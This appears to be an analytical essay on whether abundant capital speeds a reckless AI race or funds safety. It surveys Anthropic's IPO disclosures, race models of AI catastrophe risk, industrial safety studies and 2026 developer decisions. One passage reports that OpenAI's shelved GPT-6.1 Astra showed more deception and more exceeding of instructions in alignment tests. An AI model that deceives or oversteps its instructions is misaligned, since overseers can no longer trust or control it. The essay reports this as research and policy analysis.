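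A long list of warnings in a prospectus is partly a legal precaution, since shareholders find it harder to sue over a risk the company disclosed. The list is also written for shareholders. In *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, Chakravorti (2026), a business dean at Tufts University who runs a register of AI harms, objects that the filing counts harms only as possible costs to Anthropic. The filing mentions overreliance on AI once and never mentions workers losing their skills because of it. Chakravorti wants Anthropic to publish a second document about risks to the public. Mowshowitz, who writes widely read commentary on AI, thinks the filing plays down the danger to make Anthropic sound like a normal company.

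Anthropic sold 980 million shares at $83 each, and they rose 17% on the first day, which valued the company at about $1.75 trillion, according to the Associated Press's *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (November 2026). Anthropic got the offer price it wanted, which implied a valuation of about $1.5 trillion, despite doubts among its own investors. Deutscher reports that some of them had thought that valuation unrealistic and that one had suggested a figure closer to $1 trillion.

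A high valuation doesn't show that investors ignored the risks. Suppose they require a return of 10% a year and expect profits to grow by 6% a year forever. Each dollar of next year's profit then adds 1 / (0.10 − 0.06), or $25, to the company's value. If they also see a 1% chance each year of a disaster that ends the company, that figure falls to roughly 1 / (0.10 + 0.01 − 0.06), or $20, so even a small risk lowers the price by a fifth. But outsiders can't tell whether a valuation of $1.5 trillion includes no such discount or is about $1.9 trillion reduced by one.

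The risk of extinction is even harder to price, because an investor who sells AI shares to escape it has nothing safer to buy. Smaller safety problems can be hard to notice among ordinary share price movements. The shares fell below $83 within a week of the listing and stood about 45% above it by December 4. That rise alone was worth more than $600 billion, so a $5 billion settlement would hardly have been noticeable in the share price.

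A falling share price would also put limited pressure on Anthropic's managers. Mowshowitz expects the founders to stay in control indefinitely through a special class of shares, and notes that the company had $131 billion on hand before the listing. But it has committed to spend roughly $800 billion on computing, so it will probably need investors' goodwill again.

### What private and public investors overlook

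One reply to O'Reilly is that private investors often know more than public ones. They can question managers, see confidential test results and sometimes sit on the board, whereas public shareholders depend largely on what the company publishes. The investors who pushed OpenAI's valuation down were private. But access helps only if investors use it, and competition for deals in a boom gives them reason to ask fewer questions.

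Companies leave much of the risk from AI out of their public disclosures. Allmendinger and colleagues compared 9,001 AI incidents from public databases with 18,229 company filings to the SEC. For 1,901 of the incidents, they could check filings from both before and after the incident. Half of these involved a kind of risk that the company never disclosed, and companies reported fewer than 2% of the incidents themselves. OpenAI, which doesn't yet file public reports, was linked to more incidents than any company in the study except Alphabet.

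The filings tend to leave out harms that don't cost shareholders money. They covered the relevant kind of risk for 67% of system failures, such as security holes and false answers, but for only 2% of harms to society, such as disinformation. For example, Alphabet warned of the kind of risk that materialised when its Gemini chatbot told a student to die, but gave no similar warning about a change to Google's search that cut traffic to independent Turkish news sites by 60–80%. US law requires companies to disclose what matters to a reasonable investor, and a harm that costs shareholders nothing may not qualify.

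Disclosure is improving for some risks. The share of incidents with no matching disclosure fell from 68% in 2022 to 26% in the first half of 2026, but for harms to society it was still 96% from 2024 onwards. Disclosure can also change conduct. Allmendinger and colleagues cite research showing that injuries in US mines fell after operators had to include their safety records in financial filings. This finding supports O'Reilly's case for earlier listings, at least for injuries that a company can count.

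Harms that cost a company nothing are missing from its price whether capital is plentiful or scarce, so surplus capital doesn't explain their absence. Allmendinger and colleagues want public authorities to turn such harms into costs, for instance through fines. The EU's AI Act allows fines of up to 7% of worldwide annual turnover for prohibited practices. For OpenAI, that would be about $3.5 billion, or less than 0.3% of a valuation of 25 times revenue. For a company valued at five times its revenue, the same percentage fine would take 1.4% of the valuation. When valuations are high relative to revenue, even a large fine therefore looks small to the shareholders who bear it.

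## Whether more money makes AI developers race faster

The fourth premise is that surplus money rewards speed and that developers take less care when they move faster. Economists have studied a similar idea by modelling races between developers to build a powerful technology first.

Extra capital can fund more developers in such a race, give each developer more to spend, or raise the winner's expected gain. A funding boom may do all three at once, but they work differently in the models, and under some conditions extra money makes the outcome safer.

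### More developers

Much of the later work builds on a model in *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013). Each of n teams has a random skill level between 0 and μ and chooses a safety level, s, between 0 and 1. A team's score is its skill minus its safety, and the team with the highest score builds the first powerful AI. That AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. Enmity, e, measures how much a team minds losing, from 0, where the team doesn't care who wins, to 1, where it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

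If no team knows how skilled anyone is, including itself, each of the n teams chooses a safety level of s = μ/(en), or full safety if that exceeds 1. With μ = e = 1, the risk of disaster is 50% with two teams and 80% with five. A small cut in safety raises a team's chance of winning by the same amount however many rivals it has. But a team with many rivals probably won't win, so it gives less weight to the risk that its own win would end in disaster.

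The result can reverse when each team knows only its own skill. Then only weak teams cut corners, and a weak team is unlikely to beat many others. If e is 0.5 and μ is 6, so that skill matters far more than corner-cutting, the risk falls from about 2% with two teams to 0.5% with five.

Unlike that model, *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) gives each firm a budget. The firms race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do a wide range of mental work at least as well as people. Each firm divides its resources between speed, which improves its chance of being first, and safety, which lowers the risk of "doom" but slows the work. When more firms share the same total resources, each puts a larger fraction of its own into speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more dangerous.

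Once the number of firms passes a critical level, they keep racing even though each expects AGI's arrival to leave it worse off. In a summary from the University of Chicago's public policy school (UChicago Harris, 2026), Dziuda explains that doom would hurt a firm whether or not it had raced, so it may as well compete and hope to win.

Abundant capital adds developers to the race if it funds companies that would otherwise not exist. But it also increases the total funding that developers share.

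### More money for each developer

Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that giving every firm more resources always brings AGI sooner. Below a critical number of firms, the extra resources reduce the risk of doom at the moment AGI arrives, and above it they increase that risk.

A simpler game with the same elements and invented figures shows how this can happen. Each firm puts a share of its resources into speed, and its yearly rate of reaching AGI is that share times its resources. If it reaches AGI first, its chance of causing doom equals that share, so a firm that puts 20% into speed runs a 20% risk. Safe AGI gives the winner a payoff of 1, doom gives every firm a payoff of −1, and firms discount future payoffs at 10% a year. The table shows what happens when every firm's resources rise fivefold, from 0.2 to 1.

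| Firms | Risk at arrival, before | Risk at arrival, after | Average wait, before | Average wait, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20.7% | 14.5% | 24.1 years | 6.9 years |
| 2 | 23.2% | 21.4% | 10.8 years | 2.3 years |
| 3 | 25.0% | 25.0% | 6.7 years | 1.3 years |
| 5 | 27.3% | 28.2% | 3.7 years | 0.7 years |

A firm with one rival wants AGI to arrive, and impatience tempts it to rush. Extra resources shorten the wait even if the firm doesn't rush, so it can put a larger share of its resources into safety. With five firms, each would rather AGI never arrived and holds back partly to postpone the disaster. Extra resources bring AGI close whatever any one firm does, so holding back delays it less.

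With two firms, even the safer outcome raises the chance of doom within five years from about 9% to 19%, because AGI is much more likely to arrive in that time.

Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, examine cheaper computing power, which has much the same effect as a bigger budget. Developers in their model divide computing between performance and safety according to two formulas:

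performance = B × (computing for performance)^β

safety = A × (computing for safety)^α × performance^(−θ)

Safety here means the odds that a developer causes no disaster, and θ measures how much harder a system becomes to make safe as it becomes more capable. Suppose α and β are both 0.5, and a developer with an 80% chance of avoiding disaster gets four times as much computing for both safety and performance. Its performance doubles, and its chance of avoiding disaster rises to 85% if θ is 0.5 but falls to 74% if θ is 1.5. When identical developers compete, cheaper computing also makes the outcome less safe if θ is greater than α/β and safer if θ is smaller.

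The effect also depends on who gets the money. In the model, a large enough subsidy to one developer makes disaster very unlikely, because its rivals can no longer compete and it can concentrate on safety. A small subsidy may make disaster more likely. Even backing a developer that is somewhat more safety-conscious than its rivals often reduces safety, and Jensen and colleagues find a reliable benefit only when the difference is large. Investors in 2026 have put huge sums into a few companies, including both OpenAI and Anthropic, which looks more like subsidising close rivals than giving one developer an unbeatable lead.

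More money doesn't always buy more computing. If chipmakers can't increase production, developers with twice as much money may bid up the price of the same chips. Where extra computing is available, much of it probably goes into development. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, reports that at least 73% of the computing costs in one leading developer's 2026 accounts were for purposes other than serving paying customers. That share includes safety research as well as work on more capable models.

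### A larger prize

A race can also speed up because winning becomes more valuable. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models labs that compete for commercial leadership. The race begins when AI can automate machine learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Each lab decides how much of its computing power to use to make its AI more capable. A catastrophe at any lab wipes out what all of them stand to gain.

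Slowing down gives safety research more time. In the model, a lab accepts another month of delay only if the delay reduces danger by more than a certain hurdle, measured as a reduction in the accumulated risk of catastrophe. For N labs of equal standing,

hurdle = Nr + κ(N − 1)π

where r is the monthly discount rate, κ is how much a month's head start improves a lab's odds of winning, and π is the prize as a share of everything the labs could gain. The term Nr reflects the fact that each lab bears only one Nth of the danger its own speed adds. The other term comes from the chance to take the prize from rivals.

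With three labs, r is 0.25%, κ is 0.075 and π is 0.5, so the hurdle is 0.75% plus 7.5%, or about 8.3% a month. The hurdle is 5.0% with two labs and 10.6% with four. A rule that set the same pace for every lab would leave their chances of winning unchanged, so together they would accept a delay that reduced danger by as little as 0.25% a month.

The table shows the results. The smaller and larger prizes are a third and three times the size of the normal one.

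| Case | Computing spent on capability | Length of race | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common rule for all labs | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| Two labs | 11% | 28 months | 53% |
| Three labs | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Four labs | 95% | 15 months | 81% |
| Three labs, smaller prize | 8% | 29 months | 49% |
| Three labs, larger prize | 95% | 15 months | 81% |

These figures describe a scenario, not a forecast. The 18 months and the 75% come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and Gan chose κ so that three labs would race at that speed. Gan then uses the model to calculate how much the result would change with a different number of labs, a different prize or a common rule. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25% instead, a common rule reduces it to about 4%, and competition for the prize explains less than half of the reduction on average.

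The effect of adding labs also depends on whether each extra lab is assumed to add danger of its own. In the main version, the total danger at a given pace stays the same however many labs there are. If each extra lab does add danger, individual labs may slow down as their number grows, but the total risk still rises in the cases that Gan calculated.

Investors can raise the prize by putting a higher value on market leadership. They can also increase κ by favouring whichever company is ahead, so that an early launch brings in money for the next model. Doubling κ in the three-lab case has the same effect as tripling the prize. This is the closest match to the fourth premise.

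But abundant capital could also reduce κ. If a developer that has fallen behind can raise another $10 billion and catch up, being first matters less. A report by the research organisation RAND describes two views of how long an early lead in AGI would last: rivals may invest and imitate until the lead disappears, or AGI may differ from earlier technologies in ways that let the leader stay ahead permanently. Developers who believe an early lead would be permanent have much more reason to hurry, as did the dot-com companies that tried to "get big fast".

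Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026), in *AI Safety and Competition*, consider two firms that must each decide whether to release a finished AI system now or test it first. Releasing early wins a larger share of the market, and the lead can last because users supply data that improve the product and find it inconvenient to switch. Both firms may then release too early, even though their combined profits would be higher if both waited. Sometimes each firm would wait if it expected the other to, but releases early because it fears the other will release first.

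Competition can also delay a release, because a firm may let its rival go first to learn whether the technology is safe. Choi and colleagues find that, for a given first-mover advantage, firms rush when the technology is fairly likely to be safe. As the likelihood that it is unsafe rises, they begin to wait for each other, and when it is high enough neither releases early. A large prize is therefore most likely to make developers rush when they consider the risk modest.

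### When competitors slow down

Cheap capital can make developers more patient, because delay costs less when the required return is low. In the hurdle formula with three labs, reducing the required return from 25% to 20% a year lowers the hurdle by about one percentage point, while doubling the prize raises it by 2.5 points. If a boom did both, the labs would race faster overall.

Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, ask when two profit-seeking firms would slow down voluntarily. In their model, safety research advances at a constant speed, g, slower than the firms' top speed of 1. If the leading firm's capability gets ahead of safety, the firms face a continuing risk of a disaster that would end both their profits. A firm's profits grow with its own capability at rate α and shrink with its rival's at rate β.

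The outcome depends on λ, which summarises how dangerous it is to race:

- If λ is below (1 − g)(α − β), the firms can't sustain a safe pace, and racing is an equilibrium.
- If λ is between that value and (1 − g)α, they may race or keep pace with safety research.
- If λ is above (1 − g)α, keeping a safe pace is an equilibrium and permanent racing is not.

If g is 0.5, α is 2 and β is 1, the two cutoffs are 0.5 and 1. With a constant danger of 0.9, both firms would be better off if both slowed down, but neither gains by slowing down alone if it expects the other to race forever. If investors then begin to pay more for capability and α rises to 3, the cutoffs become 1 and 1.5, and a danger of 0.9 no longer supports a safe pace. Greater patience makes a safe pace easier to support if danger grows as capability moves further ahead of safety, but has no effect if the danger is constant.

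Secrecy can also prevent restraint. When firms can hide new models for longer before deploying them, a firm that breaks an informal truce can build a larger lead before its rival responds. Fudenberg and Koh find that this can make a safe pace impossible to sustain at intermediate levels of danger.

Some theorists doubt that danger slows a race at all. In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a catastrophe would hurt every competitor, and each one faces the same risk whether it deploys now or later, so the size of the catastrophe doesn't deter it from deploying early. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, by contrast, a leader can reduce the danger by pausing, because safety research catches up in the meantime.

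### Races on little money and safety that pays

A race doesn't need abundant capital. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, development costs nothing, and firms can still race forever because rivalry and a valuable prize are enough. In practice, developers have to buy computing power, so money limits how fast they can go and how many of them can compete. A shortage of venture capital would affect them unequally, because Google and Meta can pay for AI out of their other businesses. The race might continue with fewer independent companies.

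A more basic objection is that speed and safety may go together. Jensen and colleagues represent this with a low or negative θ, and give the example of driverless cars, which few people will buy unless they are both capable and safe. Extra computing then improves both. It should also reduce other faults that customers notice, but it is less likely to reduce the risk of rare disasters.

Delay also helps only if someone uses the time to make AI safer. In Gan's model, if safety knowledge doesn't grow, going slowly only means living with dangerous systems for longer, and even a common rule wouldn't slow the labs down. Gan's companion paper cites work by Trammell and Aschenbrenner showing that faster progress can reduce total risk when staying at the current level of technology is dangerous. A boom that paid for much more safety research could therefore speed up AI and still reduce the danger.

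### Audits without a speed limit

On September 29, 2026, the US president signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with the heads of five AI developers (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI) and the chipmaker Nvidia. The companies agreed to monitor their models' capabilities and alignment (whether the models pursue the goals their developers intend), have an internal team check that the controls work, hire an outside auditor, and let an independent board committee oversee the results. The accord is voluntary, has no penalties and doesn't limit how fast the companies develop AI.

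Gan concludes that the accord would not slow the race, because a company that speeds up still gains as much as before. The accord could reduce risk by making labs do more safety work, but they would offset some of the benefit. If three labs each raised safety research from 5% to 25% of their computing, they would also raise capability research from 50% to 75% by taking computing away from customers. The chance of catastrophe would fall from 75% to about 54%. Adding a common speed rule would lower it to about 4%.

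A promise by one lab to go slowly would also help less than a rule for all. If one of the three cut its capability research to the level of the common rule, the other two would cut theirs only from 50% to 35%. The chance of catastrophe would fall to 57%, and this drop is about a quarter of what a rule for all three would achieve. The model doesn't include the effects of the audits. Auditors who could delay a release, for instance, might also slow the race.

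### What developers did in 2026

If the fourth premise is right, we would expect developers to cut safety work short to keep up with competitors or to attract investors. Trout pointed to reports that leading companies rushed tests for dangerous capabilities or ran them only after release. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped a commitment to pause development or delay releases when its safety measures lagged behind its models. Later that year, however, it delayed training its next model.

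OpenAI's releases in 2026 offer evidence on both sides. Fadilpašić (2026), in *OpenAI warns about how good Astra model is at cracking cybersecurity*, reports that the company paused GPT-6 Astra because it triggered safety protocols, then released it about a month later, in early September, with a warning about its hacking ability. The length of the pause alone doesn't show whether OpenAI had enough time to fix the problems or made a hurried compromise.

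Later that month OpenAI cancelled the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Ray (2026) reports in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* that the company confirmed the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety. Jackson (2026) writes in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call* that in alignment tests the model was more prone to deception than earlier ones and more likely to exceed its instructions in pursuit of a task. Jackson credits OpenAI for the decision but objects that a private company shouldn't be the one to make it.

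The cancellation is strong evidence against the idea that developers always put speed first. OpenAI still completed the first part of its funding round in November. But it was already selling GPT-6 Astra, and a company with nothing else to sell might have found it much harder to cancel.

People in the industry mostly blame rivalry for the pressure to hurry. In Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called it "absurd" to race ahead at all costs given the stakes. Researcher Jacob Coxon said he was leaving Anthropic because he didn't want to contribute to its race with OpenAI. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the United States couldn't pause because China wouldn't. None of the three named surplus investment as the cause.

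When people at AI companies blame competitors for the race, their statements don't rule out that money also speeds it up. They may find it easier to blame competitors than their own investors, and investors' money helped create some of those competitors. Axios also notes that building AI has become enormously lucrative, which makes leadership a bigger prize. Rivalry and the expected prize would make developers hurry even with little money, but funding helps explain why so many of them can afford to compete.

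To separate these influences, researchers would need dated records of how long each developer tested each model, how much cash the developer had, when it next planned to raise money, and when its rivals released models. Shorter testing after rivals' launches but not before funding rounds would point to rivalry. Shorter testing before funding rounds, even when no rival had launched anything, would be much better evidence that investors reward speed.

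## When financial slack pays for safety

The rival hypothesis is that companies short of money cut safety first, and that companies close to failure take risks because they have little left to lose. If so, financial slack, the money a firm holds beyond its immediate needs, would make AI safer, and a slump would be more dangerous than a boom. Researchers have tested this hypothesis much more thoroughly than the one about abundant capital, but in airlines, factories and mines rather than in AI.

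### Why poor firms might be more dangerous

Safety costs money now and saves money later, mostly by preventing accidents. Cohn and Wardlaw (2016), in *Financing Constraints and Workplace Safety*, argue that this makes safety spending especially easy to cut. A $1 million programme that would save a company $400,000 a year for five years is a good investment, but a company with six months of cash may close before it sees much of the savings. Safety specialists repeatedly told Cohn and Wardlaw that tight budgets hindered their work.

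One example is the 2005 explosion at BP's Texas City refinery, which killed 15 workers. US investigators partly blamed a decision to save money by not replacing a worn valve. BP was highly profitable at the time, so a company can cut safety spending even when it has plenty of money.

Limited liability gives the owners of firms near bankruptcy a further reason to take risks. Suppose a company owes lenders $100 million next year. A careful plan will bring in $90 million for certain. A fast plan that skips safety tests has a 20% chance of bringing in $300 million and otherwise brings in nothing. The table shows what the owners can expect to keep after paying the lenders, for different amounts of spare cash.

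| Spare cash | Careful plan | Fast plan |
|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | $40 million |
| $50 million | $40 million | $50 million |
| $100 million | $90 million | $60 million |

The careful plan always produces more in total, but the owners prefer it only if the company has more than $62.5 million to spare. With less, they gamble with the lenders' money and the users' safety. Cohn and Wardlaw cite a 1997 study by Dionne and co-authors that fits this pattern, in which debt appeared to affect airlines' accident rates only when the airline owed more than it owned.

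Most startups have little debt, but long-term commitments to buy computing can put an AI developer in a similar position.

### Airline profits and accidents

*Profitability and Product Quality* (Rose, 1990) compared accidents at 35 large US airlines between 1957 and 1986 with each airline's operating margin (profit before interest and tax, as a share of revenue) in the previous year. A margin 7.6 percentage points higher was associated with 7.4% fewer accidents. For a typical airline in the early 1980s, that would mean 3.17 accidents per million departures instead of 3.42.

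Good managers might make an airline both profitable and safe, which would produce the same pattern even if money had no effect. So Rose also compared each airline with its own average over time, and the link between profit and safety became stronger. She used the previous year's profits, so the cost of an accident couldn't explain the low profits. This is good evidence of a causal effect, though not as good as an experiment.

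The effect seemed strongest at smaller airlines, and Rose found no clear effect on accidents at the largest. In reports of less serious incidents from 1981 to 1986, an extra percentage point of margin went with 4–8% fewer incidents at small airlines but slightly more at large ones. Airlines may differ in how fully they report incidents, so the accident figures are more reliable. Rose suggests that regulators may watch the largest airlines more closely, leaving them less freedom to cut safety when profits fall.

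BYU News' *BYU study finds unexplored link between airlines' profitability and their accident rates* describes a study by Madsen of 133 US airlines from 1990 to 2007. The airlines were safest when their finances were either much better or much worse than in the recent past. Each 10% deviation from an airline's profit goal, in either direction, went with a 7% lower chance of an accident. Madsen suspects that managers close to a profit goal unconsciously trim safety spending to reach it.

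Rose's results suggest that a sharp fall in profits is dangerous, while Madsen's suggest that narrowly missing a profit target is worse. The studies cover different periods and measure profits differently, so neither refutes the other. If Madsen is right, a startup may be most tempted to skip tests when it falls just short of the results it needs for its next funding round.

### Windfalls, injuries and pollution

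Cohn and Wardlaw matched injury records from US workplaces between 2002 and 2009 with the finances of the listed companies that owned them. When a company's debt rose by one standard deviation relative to its assets, injuries the following year were 5.6% higher. Companies with more cash also had fewer injuries, but this link disappeared in comparisons of the same workplace at different times. That is a problem for the rival hypothesis that abundant funding improves safety, because a funding boom provides cash.

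Cohn and Wardlaw found better support in three events that changed some companies' cash flow but not others': a 2004 tax holiday on profits brought home from abroad, the financial crisis of 2007–08, and large swings in the oil price. The results imply that a one-standard-deviation increase in cash flow cuts injuries by 8.4% to 11.9%. They concede that they can't completely isolate the effect of money, but any other explanation would have to account for the same pattern in three events that mostly affected different companies.

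Research on faulty products supports the same conclusion. *Impact of Financial Leverage on the Incidence and Severity of Product Failures* (Kini, Shenoy and Subramaniam, 2017) found that companies with more debt, or a higher risk of financial distress, were more likely to recall products, and that their recalls were more frequent and more severe. The study used two shocks that reduced cash flow across whole industries, and found more recalls among companies that had more debt due when the financial crisis began.

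Pollution is a closer match to AI risk because it harms people outside the company. *Financial Constraints and Corporate Environmental Policies* (Xu and Kim, 2022) studied toxic releases by listed US companies. In their summary of the work, Xu and Kim report that easier access to money cut releases by 8% to 18% in three separate tests. One test used the same 2004 tax holiday as Cohn and Wardlaw, so the two studies aren't fully independent. Another used rises in the value of companies' property, which made it easier to borrow.

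The remaining test comes closest to measuring the effect of abundant investment capital. When savers put money into mutual funds, the funds buy more of the shares they already hold, which raises the prices of those shares for a while even if the companies haven't changed. Those companies can then sell new shares on better terms. Xu and Kim found that companies in this position polluted less. Similarly, Goetz (2018), in *Financial Constraints and Corporate Environmental Responsibility*, reports that toxic emissions fell at plants whose parent companies were more exposed to an easing of US monetary policy.

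Money helped most where oversight was weakest. It affected small polluters, which regulators watch less closely, much more than large ones, and its effects grew when enforcement or outside monitoring weakened. Xu and Kim conclude that companies decide when and where to pollute based on what it will cost them. Since regulators penalise careless AI developers only lightly, this finding would suggest that money matters more for safety in AI than in most industries.

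Extra money also reduces harm more where there is more harm to reduce. Altiorem's *Counterproductive sustainable investing* summarises research on US companies from 2002 to 2020, which found that high emitters cut their emissions significantly after positive financial shocks, while low emitters barely changed theirs.

### When a boom raises injuries

These windfalls gave companies money without giving them a new reason to hurry, whereas a boom often gives them both. *Demand Conditions and Worker Safety* (Charles, Johnson and colleagues, 2022) separated the two effects in US metal mines, using changes in world metal prices that no single mine could control. Higher prices substantially increased injuries and breaches of safety rules, but shocks that only increased a mine's cash flow reduced injuries.

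Safety takes time, and lost time costs more in a boom. Suppose a mine earns a profit of $10,000 an hour and has to stop for five hours to repair a conveyor belt, losing $50,000. If a higher metal price triples its hourly profit, the same stop costs $150,000. The mine's managers are then more tempted to put off the repair, even though the mine can afford more repairs than before.

In mining, then, extra cash improved safety, as the rival hypothesis predicts, but booms worsened it because the reward for producing quickly outweighed the benefit of having more money. An AI funding boom similarly gives developers money for testing and can raise the value of launching first. Nobody has measured which effect is larger in AI.

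### Owners, lenders and attention to safety

Private equity buyouts usually load a company with debt, so the rival hypothesis predicts more injuries afterwards. Cohn, Nestoriak and Wardlaw (2020), in *Private Equity Buyouts and Workplace Safety*, found the opposite. They compared workplaces of listed US companies bought between 1997 and 2007 with similar workplaces in the same industries. From the four years before a buyout to the four years after, annual injuries fell by 0.74 to 1.00 per 100 employees (11.1% to 15.0%) relative to the comparison group. Surprise inspections also found fewer violations, which makes it less likely that the new owners were simply hiding injuries.

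Debt still seemed to do some harm, because injuries fell less after buyouts that used more of it. But other changes outweighed that harm. Executives told Cohn and colleagues that the new owners collected more information, monitored operations more closely and concentrated on the core business. Companies whose injuries fell further were also more likely to list on the stock market later, usually the most profitable way for the owners to sell. Investors choose which companies to buy, so the comparison can't prove that buyouts caused the improvement. But it suggests that attentive owners can matter more than spare cash, and venture investors may give up that attention when they compete for deals.

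Close supervision doesn't always make a company safer. Lenders gain power over a company when it breaks the terms of a loan, and *Creditor Control Rights and Workplace Safety* (2023) finds that pressure from these lenders made workplaces more dangerous. Managers cut costs because the lenders wanted their money back.

The effect of debt also depends on whether the borrower really has to repay it. *Debt enforcement, financial leverage, and product failures* compares China and the United States and finds that debt can have opposite effects on product failures under different enforcement systems.

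### How far AI developers resemble these firms

Airlines and factories already know many ways to prevent accidents. An airline with more money can replace old aircraft and train its pilots better, and the results are fairly predictable. AI developers can pay for more tests for wrong answers and better protection against hackers. But they don't yet have a proven method for making a highly capable system pursue the right goals, so extra money may fund research that doesn't improve safety.

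The companies in these studies were also mostly established businesses. A manufacturer with a tax windfall might repair its machines because it has no urgent plan to grow. An AI startup raises money by promising to grow, and its investors expect it to spend most of the money on growth. The evidence therefore applies best to a small developer that has a product, knows what is wrong with it and can't afford to fix it. It is weak evidence of what another $50 billion would do at a company that has already raised more than $100 billion.

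Some safety work is also a business. In *How profits can drive AI safety*, Ralston argues that making AI safe can be profitable, as cybersecurity is. Ralston runs a venture fund based on this idea, and its startups include one that verifies where AI systems are running and another that develops insurance standards for AI agents. Plentiful capital should make such companies easier to start. But Ralston concedes that profit alone is unlikely to solve the most serious dangers, such as powerful systems with the wrong goals.

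### Developers that paid for delay

Investors will sometimes fund an AI developer that is in no hurry to sell a product, as Safe Superintelligence shows. Ilya Sutskever, previously OpenAI's chief scientist, founded the company with two partners in June 2024. They announced that its first product would be a safe superintelligence, an AI far more capable than people, and that it would sell nothing until that was ready. They said this would protect their work from short-term commercial pressure. By April 2025 the company had reportedly raised about $3 billion without a product, most recently at a valuation of $32 billion.

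Few investors would accept such terms when money is scarce, so this case supports the rival hypothesis. But the company publishes little about its research, and outsiders can't check whether it has used the time to make AI safer. It also has no customers to complain. The promise may not last, since Sutskever said in a November 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that the plan might change, partly because letting the world see powerful AI in use has value.

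Anthropic could also afford to wait. On November 30, 2026, eleven days after the company's $81 billion share offering, chief executive Dario Amodei announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that it had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, to January. He said that the company would use the time to improve security and alignment, and that no incident had prompted the decision. Anthropic also risked losing sales by pausing the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improved.

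A company about to run out of cash could hardly have done this. But Amodei had already argued publicly for slowing down, so conviction may explain the delay better than money does. In *Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'* (December 2026), the AI Futures Project estimated that the six-week training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. Smaller-scale research continues at Anthropic during the delay. The estimate excludes any gains the company makes from better security, which could be worth more than the lost days.

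### Safety grades and funding

If money buys safety, the best-funded developers should have the best safety records. No full record of harm exists, but the *AI Safety Index* (2026) grades nine companies on their safety practices. It is published by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns for stricter limits on advanced AI. The index's scores use the US grade scale, where an A is 4.0. The table lists each company's July 2026 grade and main sources of money.

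| Company | Score | Grade | Sources of money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | C+ | Investors, including $65 billion in the second quarter of 2026 |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | C | Investors, including $122 billion in the first quarter of 2026 |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | C | Google's other businesses |
| Meta | 1.32 | D+ | Meta's other businesses |
| Z.ai | 0.88 | D- | Investors and a Hong Kong stock market listing |
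| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 | D- | Alibaba's other businesses |
| xAI | 0.65 | F | Investors, then SpaceX, which raised $75 billion in its IPO |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | F | The hedge fund High-Flyer, which founded it |
| Mistral | 0.33 | F | Investors, including €1.7 billion in September 2025 |

The richest companies mostly score better, but xAI is a clear exception. If we exclude what SpaceX raised for itself, OpenAI has raised more money than Anthropic, Anthropic more than xAI, and xAI more than Mistral. Ranking these four by grade only swaps the first two, but a random order would match at least this closely one time in six, so this is weak evidence of a link. Rich companies also differ from poor ones in age, size, country and public scrutiny, any of which could affect their grades.

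Following the same companies over time, as Rose did with airlines, gives the rival hypothesis less support. Between the winter 2025 and summer 2026 editions, OpenAI and Anthropic raised record sums, but Anthropic's grade stayed at C+ and OpenAI's fell from C+ to C. xAI's fell from D to F, and only Meta's rose, from D to D+. The four companies with the highest grades were Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reports that, according to the reviewers, all four had weakened or dropped earlier commitments to pause development.

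Money seems to help with testing. The Future of Life Institute ranks OpenAI first for risk assessment, citing its broader set of tests and its work with a range of outside testers. But no company scored above D+ for existential safety, which concerns the largest risks.

The grades are also an imperfect measure of safety. Ten of the 37 indicators concern how much information a company shares, so a careful but secretive developer would score badly. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) points out that the scores don't certify how safely any model performs in use.

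### Two labs with the same cash

Slack and a soft budget constraint are easy to confuse because both involve a company with plenty of money. Two labs that each have $10 billion in the bank have equal slack. If one will get its next funding round whatever happens, and the other only if its new model passes a safety test run by outsiders, only the first has a soft budget constraint.

Suppose missing the next round would cost either lab's owners $10 billion, and a $1 billion safety programme would raise the chance of passing the test from 60% to 90%. For the lab that faces the test, the programme reduces the owners' expected loss by $3 billion, which is more than it costs. The programme doesn't affect the other lab's funding, so that lab will buy it only if it would prevent more than $1 billion of the lab's own losses, or if its managers care about safety for other reasons.

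Now suppose each lab has only $500 million. The lab that faces the test wants the programme but can't afford it, and might try to cheat instead. Extra cash would make this lab safer, as the rival hypothesis predicts, but would do much less for the lab with guaranteed funding, which might spend it on speed. Both hypotheses can therefore be true of different companies, because slack determines whether a lab can pay for safety, while the conditions on its next round help determine whether it wants to.

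But the condition investors set has to concern safety. If they require ten million new users by June, the lab still has a hard budget constraint, but it also has a reason to skip tests. Lenders who press a struggling factory for repayment create the same problem. Patient owners can do better. Alphabet's support gave Waymo years to test its cars, though patience alone doesn't make a company use the time well.

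The two hypotheses conflict when investors unconditionally rescue a lab that is about to fail. The rescue removes the lab's reason to gamble now, but it also leads the lab to expect another rescue later. Studies of windfalls mainly capture the first effect, because a tax holiday or an oil price swing gives a company no assurance that someone will cover its next loss. To measure the second effect, researchers would have to compare companies with equal cash but different expectations of rescue.

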